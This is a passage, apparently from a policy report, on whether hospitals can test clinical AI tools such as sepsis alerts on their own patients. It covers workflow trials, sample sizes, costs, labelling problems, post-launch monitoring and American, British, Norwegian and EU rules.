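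The study observed one tool in one programme and measured neither vision nor treatment, so it can't quantify the harm. A larger study later found better results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the model had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, while specialists who read the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8%. The tool could therefore work accurately in Thai clinics. But the programme referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including retinopathy, ungradable images and poor eyesight, and each still needed an appointment with one of the scarce specialists.

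In England, the difficulty was getting tools into use at all. In 2023, the National Health Service set aside £21 million for AI that helps read chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 12 imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England* (Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) reports on the programme, drawing on interviews, observation and documents. Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, about 18 months after the contracts were due, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients.

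The researchers traced the delays to old and varied IT systems, clinical staff who were too busy to take part, and scepticism about AI. Trusts with a dedicated project manager and committed local staff found implementation easier. The study ended too early to measure accuracy or benefit to patients, and it can't compare workflows around one model because the networks bought different products. But a year and a half after the planned start, a third of these trusts did not have their tool running, so it had no effect there, regardless of the AUROC its vendor reported.

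### Nairobi clinics before and after active support

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has come closer than most to changing only the support around a tool. It worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, which uses a large language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit. The program shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may want to consider, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician must review. Clinicians can reject the advice.

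*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without a program called AI Consult. The program ran silently for the second group, so the researchers knew what it would have shown them. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits, in which clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

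The early results bear more directly on workflow. The researchers counted visits that ended red, meaning that the clinician had not resolved the problem. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended red, so having the program made hardly any difference. Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues showed clinicians how to use the advice, managers tracked each clinician's unresolved red alerts, and the company rewarded good use. The share of visits ending red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the program and stayed near 40% among those without it.

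The control group makes this more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, because a change in the patients or the season would have affected both groups. But Penda did not assign the active support at random. Clinicians might have used the program more as they got used to it, even without the active support, and a company refining a new product tends to fix small faults. Rewarding people for clearing red alerts is also risky, since the software that gives the advice also determines when an alert clears. The doctors' independent ratings reduce this concern, because they show that care improved by a standard other than the program's own.

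The benefit to patients is less certain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the program uses, helped run the study.

### A trial that varies the workflow

These studies make it very likely that staffing and integration affect results, and in some places determine them. They don't show how large this effect is compared with the effect of a better model. MetroHealth's trial compared having both a flag and a pharmacist with having neither. The TREWS studies compared clinicians who responded with clinicians who didn't, and the New Jersey hospitals changed several things at once. Only the Kenyan and Brazilian studies changed the support or the route while keeping much else the same, and neither randomized the change.

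A trial could settle this by varying the model and the workflow at once. Several hospitals would run two models on every patient, for example versions 1 and 2 of Epic's sepsis alert, which the health systems in Wong and colleagues' study already calculated side by side. Each ward would be randomly assigned one model and one workflow. In the basic workflow, a flag appears in the patient's record. The supported workflow also sends the flag to a nurse who has time set aside for it and the authority to order blood tests. The table shows invented results for the share of septic patients who receive antibiotics within an hour of their score crossing the alert threshold.

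| | Flag only | Flag and responding nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40% | 52% |
| Version 2 | 45% | 65% |

In this example, adding the nurse gains 12 points with version 1 and 20 with version 2, an average of 16. Upgrading from version 1 to version 2 gains 5 points without the nurse and 13 with one, an average of 9. A hospital with money for only one change should hire the nurse. But the two changes reinforce each other, because making both gains 25 points, 8 more than the sum of the separate gains of 12 and 5.

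If one model sends more alerts than the other, the nurse will be busier, and the trial will mix the effect of accuracy with the effect of workload. The hospitals should choose thresholds that give both models the same number of alerts per shift. They should also start the clock at the same clinical event for everyone, such as arrival or the first abnormal vital sign, because two models will flag the same patient at different times. The table's measure does not meet this requirement, which is a reason to use it only as an illustration. The trial should also count how many patients without an infection receive antibiotics, because hospitals can easily make treatment faster by giving antibiotics to everybody.

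Assigning wards instead of patients keeps a nurse from treating some patients under one workflow and some under the other, but it makes the trial larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 68% in the share of patients treated within an hour, a trial that assigned individual patients would need about 560 septic patients in each group. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes because they share staff, so the number has to be multiplied by

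1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of septic patients per ward and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the requirement doubles to about 1,100. For a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, it would be about 6,400 in each group. The five Johns Hopkins hospitals saw 9,805 sepsis cases in two years, so a trial of deaths would need several health systems. Showing that the nurse and the better model reinforce each other would take roughly four times as many patients again, if that effect were as large as the main ones.

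Trials on this scale are possible. NEJM Journal Watch describes one that assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without an early-warning model based on nurses' record-keeping. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the model and 0.95% in the others. The researchers varied only whether staff had the model. With the same number of units, they could have given every unit the model and varied who responded to its warnings.

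## Whether a single hospital can run a meaningful test

A trial with 60,000 admissions is beyond any single hospital. A local validation is much smaller, but the hospital still needs enough septic patients for a meaningful result and someone with the time and skill to identify them. Large academic centres usually have both, but they account for only 35% of American hospital admissions (Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, 2024, *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*). The case for testing everywhere therefore depends on what other hospitals can manage.

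### How many cases a test needs

The number of septic patients limits how precisely a hospital can measure sensitivity, however many other patients it sees. The 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true sensitivity and n is the number of septic patients. For a sensitivity of 60%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05², or about 369 cases.

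The five-and-a-half-month silent run at Mass General Brigham provides real counts for this formula. Two of the system's nine hospitals are critical access hospitals, an American category for mostly rural hospitals with no more than 25 beds. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports how many cases each type of hospital had.

| Hospitals | Definition of sepsis | Cases | Margin, in points | Time to reach 369 cases |
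|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two academic | Sepsis-3 | 3,354 | 1.7 | under 3 weeks |
| Five community | Sepsis-3 | 2,376 | 2 | about 4 weeks |
| Two critical access | Sepsis-3 | 102 | 10 | 20 months |
| Two critical access | Adult Sepsis Event | 31 | 17 | 5½ years |
| Two critical access | SEP-1 | 19 | 22 | 9 years |

In a test with 19 cases, a tool that catches 60% of sepsis could easily appear to catch 40% or 80%. The vendor would probably have replaced the model by the time the two hospitals had collected 369 cases under that definition.

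The community hospitals are in a much better position because they averaged 475 cases each, so a typical one could reach 369 in a little over four months. The shortage of cases is therefore a problem for very small hospitals and rarer conditions, not for every hospital outside the academic centres.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same approach for other measures of performance, which is to decide how wide an interval is acceptable and then calculate how many patients that takes. (The paper uses the full width of the interval, which is twice the margin used here.) It treats the usual minimum of 100 patients with the condition, or 200 for a calibration curve, as only a starting point, because the right number depends on the model and the patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites Steyerberg's preference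 for more than 250.

The worked example uses a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital, where 43% did. Measuring the AUROC to within 0.05 either way requires 149 patients who deteriorate, and measuring calibration requires 408. With only 100, the observed risks for a perfectly calibrated model would vary by 20 to 25 percentage points between tests. Sepsis is far rarer, so these numbers don't transfer directly, but they suggest that about 100 cases are enough to show how well a model ranks patients but not whether its predicted risks are right. The results from the two critical access hospitals fit this pattern. Their 102 cases gave an AUROC of 0.89, with a fairly narrow interval of 0.86 to 0.92.

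Estimates for particular groups of patients are less precise because they rest on fewer cases. If a tenth of the 102 patients were in a group, the margin of error for that group's sensitivity would be 30 points. Large systems have this problem too. Across all nine hospitals, only 36 septic patients were in the category for multiracial patients and those of other races, which gives a margin of 16 points.

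Retraining takes even more data. The two small hospitals would need ten years to accumulate the 250,000 visits that Mass General Brigham used. They got a locally trained model only because they belong to a system with larger hospitals.

### What a small hospital can still find out

A margin of 10 points is narrow enough for some decisions but not others. Suppose a hospital expects a tool to catch 60% of cases and mainly wants to rule out a failure like that of version 1 at Michigan, which caught 33%. With 102 cases, it could require the tool to catch at least 48. A tool with a true sensitivity of 60% would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 33% would pass less than 1% of the time. With 19 cases and a pass mark of nine, the better tool would fail 9% of the time and the worse one would pass 14% of the time, which makes the test weak but still much better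 than none. Neither sample is large enough to reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 50%.

*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* relates a study's size to the expected gain in net benefit as well as to the precision of the results. This helps a hospital judge whether more data is worth waiting for.

False alarms are much easier to measure, because nearly every patient is free of sepsis and could trigger one. The two critical access hospitals had 11,113 visits without sepsis. If the specificity were 90%, they could measure it to within about half a percentage point. At that specificity and a sensitivity of 60%, the tool would flag about 1,170 patients, or seven a day across both hospitals, and 61 of them would have sepsis. The PPV would be about 5%, and the true number needed to evaluate would probably lie between 15 and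 25, which is a narrow enough range for a manager to plan staffing.

A small hospital should therefore set its alert threshold mainly by how many alerts its staff can answer. If it instead chooses the score that catches 60% of its own 19 cases, one or two unusual patients could change the threshold a lot.

### What a local evaluation costs

Published cost figures mostly cover the whole job of putting a tool into use, including testing. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu give a 2017 estimate of nearly $220,000 for implementing one model at one institution. They attribute much of the difficulty to each hospital's customised records system, which means staff must map the data again at every site. They say that repeating the work at every American hospital would cost nearly $40 million. At $220,000 each, $40 million would cover only about 180 hospitals, so at least one of the two figures is a poor guide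 to what the next hospital will spend.

*AI procurement strategy*, by the non-profit Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), breaks down the costs of a hypothetical sepsis tool, which total over $800,000 in the first year.

| Item | Cost | Would a local test need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | $150,000 a year | Perhaps, unless the vendor offers a trial |
| Servers and storage | $75,000 | Partly |
| Data preparation and cleaning | $120,000 | Yes |
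| Connection to the records system | $200,000 | For a silent run, but not for a test on past records |
| Specialised staff, such as a data scientist | $180,000 a year | Yes, for part of the year |
| Training clinicians and managing the change | $50,000 | No |
| Eventual removal | $25,000 | No |

The last column is a judgement about what testing involves, not part of DiMe's example. If that judgement is right, a hospital that has already decided to install the tool will pay for most of these items anyway, and testing mainly adds a few months of skilled work and a delay. But if the hospital rejects the tool after a silent run, it may have spent $200,000 on a connection it won't use, which is a good reason to test on past records first.

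Small hospitals will often have more trouble finding staff than money. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, describe an academic health system that offered a note-writing tool to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user, but needed a ten-person team to set up and support it. They want hospitals to budget for validation and monitoring from the start, because the vendor's price doesn't cover them. A hospital with a two-person IT department can't provide a ten-person team. Researchers quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* found local evaluation more common at hospitals that build their own models, probably because both jobs take similar skills.

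### Who decides which patients had sepsis

Before anyone can calculate a tool's sensitivity, someone has to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. The most trusted method is to have doctors read the charts, ideally two working separately, with a third to settle disagreements. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, clinicians typically took 9.4 minutes to extract the required facts from a patient's record by hand, and 3.6 minutes with help from a language model. Sepsis charts probably take longer, since the reviewer also has to decide when the sepsis began. Even at 9.4 minutes each, one doctor would need about 44 full working weeks to read the 11,215 records from the two critical access hospitals.

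Reading a sample of charts doesn't save much of this work when cases are rare. A tool with 60% sensitivity would miss about 41 of the 102 cases, and those 41 would be spread among roughly 10,000 unflagged patients. A doctor who read 500 of those patients' charts would expect to find two of the missed cases.

Most hospitals would therefore have an analyst write a query that applies one of the standard definitions to the whole database, and ask doctors to check a few of the results. Mass General Brigham's researchers checked 35 records. A check of that size is a reasonable way to catch programming mistakes, but even if all 35 records agreed with the query, its true error rate could be as high as about 8%. A query based on cultures and antibiotics will also miss untreated cases, which are the ones an alert could help most.

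Labels also take time to arrive. The Sepsis-3 criteria used by Wong and colleagues require at least two doses of antibiotics, and count organ dysfunction up to a day after clinicians first suspect infection. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment. For slower outcomes, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier substitute, such as survival at five days instead of 30, as an early warning. But a model can keep predicting the substitute well while getting worse at predicting the outcome that matters.

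Doctors dispute sepsis labels because the definitions serve different purposes. Researchers developed Sepsis-3 to predict how badly patients with a suspected infection would fare, and it tends to include people a chart reviewer would not call septic. The Adult Sepsis Event, a tool for tracking cases, is stricter. Of the Mass General Brigham patients who left the emergency department without being admitted to that hospital, 374 met the Sepsis-3 definition and six met the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

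The choice of definition seems to matter most at small hospitals. The Adult Sepsis Event found 72% as many cases as Sepsis-3 at the academic hospitals, but only 30% as many at the critical access hospitals. Patients at the critical access hospitals may have been less ill, or the gap may arise because small hospitals send their sickest patients to larger ones. If a small hospital transfers a patient after three hours, its record can't show several days of antibiotics, so a test there may count a correct alert as a false alarm.

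A tool whose outcome comes straight from a laboratory is much easier to evaluate. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a hospital that followed a blood-culture model for a year. The laboratory identified 13.4% of the cultures as positive, which gave the hospital plenty of cases. A hospital with little experience of testing AI might do well to start with a tool like this.

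### Why accuracy is harder to measure after launch

Successful treatment, which halved the tool's PPV from 30% to 15% in the earlier example, also affects other measures. Suppose the tool flags 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients, and 20 of the other 900 also deteriorate.

| | Before launch | Recorded after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
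| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The model is exactly as good as before, but a hospital that looked only at the right-hand column might switch it off.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated how treating flagged patients can lower a model's measured performance. The study used a published model that predicts deterioration, with an AUROC of 0.86. It altered the model's records so that some untreated flagged patients received treatment, and some of those treatments prevented the bad outcome. When nearly every flagged patient got treatment and it nearly always worked, the AUROC fell to 0.24, far worse than guessing, because the patients with the highest scores were now the ones who stayed well. No real treatment for sepsis works so reliably, so a hospital would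 see a smaller drop, but it would have no simple way to tell that drop from a real decline in the model.

Sepsis alerts can also distort the results in the opposite direction by prompting the orders that classify a patient as septic, as may have happened in Houston. Both effects can occur in the same hospital, and the accuracy figure shows only their combined result.

The cleanest time to test is before staff see any alerts. A hospital that skips this test may not be able to run it later. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's model silently, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts for care. An older alert that still prompts staff contaminates even a silent test of a new model, though less so if the two flag different patients.

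There are several ways to test after launch, and none is as good as a silent run beforehand.

Hiding the alert for some patients at random, as MetroHealth did in its trial, gives the most trustworthy answer, because nobody acts on the hidden alerts. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes harder to justify as clinicians come to rely on the tool. Hiding alerts also leaves a small hospital with much less data. If the two critical access hospitals hid half of their alerts, the margin of error with Sepsis-3 would grow from 10 points to 13.

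Another option is to estimate how many bad outcomes the tool prevented and add them back. In simplified form, the calculation that Ansari and colleagues propose is

corrected PPV = (recorded cases among flagged patients + cases prevented) / flagged patients

If the alert led to 60 extra treatments, and each lowered the patient's risk by 25 percentage points, it prevented 15 cases. The corrected PPV is (15 + 15) / 100, or 30%, which is the true value. But if the hospital wrongly believed that treatment lowered the risk by 35 points, it would get 36%. The method depends on knowing how well the treatment works, which is hard to estimate from records because doctors give it to sicker patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, which doesn't fit Epic's sepsis models.

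Ansari and colleagues also review simpler methods. Adding treatment to the model as another input can make matters worse, because treated patients are usually sicker, so the model will learn to give them higher scores. Statistical alarms can detect a change in a model's calibration but don't measure its size, and one of them becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more. Tracking deaths or other outcomes avoids the problem of labels, but deaths may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the tool.

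The share of unflagged patients who stay well is useful here because it doesn't change in the table. Ansari and colleagues show that this holds as long as the tool affects care only through its alerts, but it would not hold if nurses paid less attention to unflagged patients. The measure is also insensitive when a condition is rare. At the two critical access hospitals, a tool that flagged nobody would still score 99.1%.

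### Borrowing cases, software and expertise

A small hospital doesn't have to do all of this alone. The national assurance laboratories were one attempt to share the work. Less ambitious arrangements can each relieve the hospital of a different part of the local test.

| Form of help | What it can replace | What the hospital still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled testing with similar hospitals | Collecting enough cases to measure sensitivity and calibration | Map its data, check for local faults and count its own alerts |
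| Shared software and advisers | Writing the queries and statistical code | Supply the data and check that the queries fit its records |
| Registries | Defining and following up outcomes | Enter its patients and link them to the tool's scores |
| Tests run by the vendor on local data | The technical work of running and scoring the model | Supply outcomes, set the pass mark and choose the threshold |
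| Workflow checks | A large live pilot, as a first test of the alert's route and staffing | Get its accuracy figures elsewhere |

Pooling records across hospitals is the most direct way to address the shortage of cases, and Riley and colleagues suggest it for this reason. If seven hospitals each saw as much sepsis as the average critical access hospital at Mass General Brigham, together they would have 369 Sepsis-3 cases in under six months. Privacy need not prevent pooling, since the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study each analysed their own data and shared only the results. If the group includes the larger hospital that receives the others' sickest patients, the group can also find out what happened to those patients after transfer.

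A pooled result describes the average hospital in the group, and any one member may differ from it. Statisticians handle this by combining the pooled and local results, giving the local one a weight of

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is how much true sensitivity varies between the hospitals and SE is the uncertainty in the local figure. Suppose the regional average is 60%, τ is 5 points, and a hospital with 19 cases measures its own sensitivity at 40%. Its SE is about 11 points, so its own result gets a weight of 17% and the combined estimate is 57%. If the regional figures are well established, the margin shrinks from 22 points to about 9.

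The calculation assumes that this hospital differs from the others only by the usual variation between hospitals. If its sensitivity was 40% because one laboratory feed was broken, averaging would hide the fault, so the hospital should look for such faults before combining its results with the others. Ning and colleagues accept outside data from a similar population when local cases are too few, but still want a formal test on the population that the model will serve.

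Shared software and advice help with the shortage of skills. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* proposes a hub-and-spoke network that would connect poorly resourced providers with technical, legal and regulatory help, some of it from hospitals with more experience of AI. The American government supported the spread of electronic records in a similar way, by funding centres that advised rural and underserved providers. The Health AI Partnership, which Duke's innovation institute launched in 2021, has begun a pilot. Its first group included five health systems, according to DIHI (2026). That is a small start, and it doesn't yet show that those systems can test tools well. Each hospital also has to do some of the data mapping itself, because a query written for one hospital won't work unchanged at another that stores antibiotics under different names.

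A registry collects the same facts about every patient with a condition, under one set of definitions, so it can replace much of the labelling. The German resuscitation registry did this for the RACA score. But when researchers tried the score in Asia, they could not exactly match the two datasets' categories for where cardiac arrests happened. A sepsis registry would also have to choose among competing definitions of sepsis. Its members' results would then be comparable, but the choice would not settle which patients really had sepsis.

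Vendors already have the software and the experts. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), published by the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes regularly retesting AI devices on hospitals' data, at intervals that lengthen if the results stay stable. Manufacturers would not see patients' records, and hospitals would not see the program's code. This would spare a small hospital most of the technical work. But the plan would keep the manufacturer's criteria for passing confidential, so a hospital could learn that its sepsis alert had passed without knowing whether that meant catching 60% of cases or 40%. The hospital should insist on seeing the sensitivity and the number of alerts, and get someone other than the vendor to label at least some of the cases.

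Few vendors seem ready for this role. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. It recommends statistical tests that need fewer labelled cases, which would suit small hospitals. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. Their method signals in real time when confidence in a result is low. This can help radiologists focus on doubtful scans, but a model can also be wrong when its confidence is high.

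Workflow checks need the fewest cases because they look for faults rather than measure a rate. If a fault affects a share f of patients, the chance of seeing it at least once among n patients is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Thirty patients give a 96% chance of finding a fault that affects one in ten, and 300 give a 95% chance of finding one that affects one in a hundred. Checks of the data feed can use any patients, with or without sepsis. At the rate the two critical access hospitals saw patients, 300 visits would take less than a week.

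Staff can use the same patients to check whether blood counts arrive within the first hour, and they can send a few test messages on a night shift to see whether anyone answers. These checks can't detect a model that receives the right data but ranks patients badly. A small hospital that relies on them still needs evidence from similar hospitals that the model is accurate.

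## What guidance and law ask, and what hospitals do

Neither American federal law nor British law generally requires a hospital to test an AI tool's accuracy on its own patients before using it. Most binding rules apply to the companies that make and sell the tools. Hospitals mostly get advice, which consistently recommends testing accuracy locally but less often recommends testing whether staff can act on the output.

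### American guidance and a voluntary certificate

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with CHAI, the coalition that had planned the assurance laboratories. The guidance has seven parts, most of them about governance, privacy, data security and training. It advises hospitals buying a tool to ask the vendor how it tested the tool and looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It also advises hospitals to make sure that someone has tuned the tool or tested it on local data. After launch, it recommends that hospitals keep checking their tools, most often those that inform clinical decisions.

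The guidance doesn't specify a minimum number of cases, a preferred measure or a pass mark. A hospital could follow it with a silent run of 200,000 visits, or claim to have followed it after the vendor adjusted a few settings.

Workflow gets less attention than data. The Joint Commission and CHAI warn that fitting AI into existing systems can disrupt established processes and lead to errors, and they recommend training for each role. But they don't suggest testing who receives an alert or whether that person is free to respond. The JAMA commentary *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, lists validation on local data *and workflows* among the core recommendations, which is more than the guidance itself asks for.

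Hospitals don't have to follow this guidance. CHAI (2025) said it was "to be flexibly interpreted", and the Joint Commission had not made it part of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues wrote. Palmieri and colleagues think the guidance could still matter in court, because judges partly rely on guidance from respected organisations to decide what counts as reasonable care. If a patient sued a doctor over a bad AI recommendation, the doctor could argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. This would put a small hospital that couldn't afford the checks in a difficult position, although a court might take its limited resources into account.

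In 2026 CHAI published playbooks for applying the guidance, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 healthcare organisations helped with the playbooks, which cover eight subjects, including risk assessment and managing outside suppliers. The certificate covers five areas, including monitoring and validating tools. It does not certify any product or, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, any particular use of one.

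A certified hospital could still be running a poor sepsis alert, since it can have a committee, a policy and a dashboard without knowing how many septic patients the alert misses. Certifying the organisation rather than each tool makes some sense, because vendors update their tools more often than inspectors visit. But assessors could learn more by picking one live tool and asking for its sensitivity, its alerts per shift and the name of the person who responds to them at night.

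Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. They point out that hospitals don't examine every new doctor from scratch because state agencies license doctors, and that no such agency exists for AI. This is a good argument for a central test, but hospitals would still need local tests. The Joint Commission also requires hospitals to review a newly appointed doctor's performance for a period after the doctor starts work. A hospital could similarly rely on outside evidence of an AI tool's general ability and then check its performance on site.

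### What American law requires, and of whom

The FDA regulates the makers of medical devices, so a hospital that buys a cleared device doesn't have to confirm that it works there. The FDA never reviews many tools, partly because Congress in 2016 exempted some decision-support software whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on such software. Palmieri and colleagues say that the agency focuses enforcement on AI that works without a doctor involved, and that it would need a much larger budget to cover everything else. So a hospital may use one alert that the FDA has cleared, such as TREWS, which it cleared in 2026, and another that it has never reviewed.

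In September 2025 the FDA also asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect changes in performance. The request created no duty for hospitals or manufacturers.

Federal rules on health records software used to help buyers more. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software. From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to disclose 31 facts about the tool in a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who had paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

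Both duties are about to end. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes. After public comment, it removed only 14, but it still dropped the model card requirement.

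ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments opposed the removal, and that some said the cards were really for the committees that buy tools and oversee their safety. That objection is persuasive, because a purchasing committee may need to read a card only once, so how often doctors open it is a poor measure of its value. ONC's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings doesn't show how much removing the cards saves, because *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives it as the figure for the whole rule.

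Still, a model card contains the developer's own claims. A card for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model would presumably have listed Epic's own AUROC, and no hospital could have predicted from it how much worse the model would perform at Michigan. But a careful buyer could have learned from the card where Epic had developed the model and how Epic had defined sepsis, and would have known what to test.

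Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking again at every update. A large health system has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a 25-bed hospital may not. When the health department asked the sector what it needed from government on AI, one answer was help in evaluating tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). HTI-5, which came out four months later, leaves hospitals with less information to start from.

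The nondiscrimination rule binds hospitals that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that these tools lead to discrimination. A hospital could do this for a sepsis alert without measuring how many sepsis cases the alert catches.

### Britain, Norway and the European Union

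Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, covers workflow more directly than the American guidance. *Planning for local validation and integrating a digital technology*, which the agency last reviewed in January 2023, describes local validation as essential but not legally required. Manufacturers must deliver a device with defined levels of performance, but the agency warns that a hospital's infrastructure, culture, workforce and patients can affect how well it performs. It recommends testing the device on local data, including data from particular groups of patients, and running it silently to see how its performance changes over time. It also recommends stress-testing whether the device works within the expected workflow and quickly enough for clinical deadlines. Such a test would suit the first-hour rule in Epic's second sepsis model.

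The National Health Service in England also has a safety standard, DCB0160, for organisations that deploy health software. They must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standard covers health software with or without AI. NHS England has been reviewing it, so a hospital should check which version applies.

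A hazard log suits workflow problems. For example, staff could record that a nurse might miss an alert during a shift change, and what they have done to prevent it. But the standard does not set a minimum sensitivity for a tool or a number of patients to test it on. A hospital could write a thorough safety case and still know little about how well the model ranks its patients, unless the safety officer insists on a test.

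The Norwegian Directorate of Health bases its advice on every care provider's existing legal duty to provide sound and safe care. It says an organisation should therefore test an AI system on its own representative data, even if the system has a CE mark, which lets a manufacturer sell a device in Europe. If the system performs badly for a group of patients, the organisation must plan how to give that group proper care.

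Norway also allows a hospital to limit its local test if an institution with similar patients, identical equipment and comparable clinical protocols has already validated the system. The test should be more extensive if the system will be highly autonomous, and the hospital should repeat all or part of it whenever the supplier releases an update. This is a reasonable compromise between testing once and testing at every hospital. Its weakness, which Youssef and colleagues also identified in central testing, is that there is no agreed measure of how similar two hospitals are.

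The directorate also addresses permission to use patients' records for the test, a practical obstacle that most guidance skips. Asking every patient for consent is rarely feasible, but Norwegian law can allow the use of records for internal quality assurance. If the supplier helps with the test, the hospital needs a data agreement with it before any processing starts.

European radiologists have similar advice from their own profession. Klontzas and colleagues recommend validating tools locally, even if they have a CE mark, on scans that the developer did not use and that reflect the department's own imaging protocols and patients. They also recommend evaluating performance in the intended setting and workflow, using measures that radiologists and other clinicians help choose. They rate the evidence for these recommendations as moderate, and they object to a "buyer beware" market in which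 radiologists must judge a product's value with little guidance.

The European Union's AI Act will put binding duties on hospitals as deployers, its term for organisations that use an AI system. A hospital that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. If the hospital controls the input data, it will have to make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It will also have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

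The oversight duty comes closest to a legal requirement on staffing. A hospital that sends alerts to a nurse who lacks the time to read them or the authority to act on them might struggle to show that it has met this duty. But the Act does not require deployers to measure a tool's accuracy on their own patients before launch. An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that European safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

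| Document | Whom it binds | Accuracy on local data | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nobody | Recommends tuning or testing | Recommends training, but no test |
| Joint Commission certificate | Hospitals that apply | Assesses the hospital's process | Not one of the five areas |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Hospitals with federal funding | Covers discrimination only | Not covered |
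| MHRA guidance | Nobody | Recommends a test | Recommends a test |
| DCB0160 | NHS organisations in England | Sets no test | Covers hazards in use |
| Norwegian Directorate of Health | Care providers, through their general duty of sound care | Recommends a test | Partly, through clinical protocols |
| Klontzas and colleagues | Nobody | Recommend a test | Recommend evaluating within it |
| EU AI Act | Users of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Requires monitoring, but no test before launch | Requires capable oversight staff |

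### The precedent of clinical laboratories

Hospital laboratories in the United States already have a duty to test purchased products on site, under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. When a laboratory introduces a test system the FDA has cleared, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's claims for accuracy, precision and measurable range before it reports any patient results. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. A laboratory that modifies a test or develops its own must establish the test's performance itself, which takes more work.

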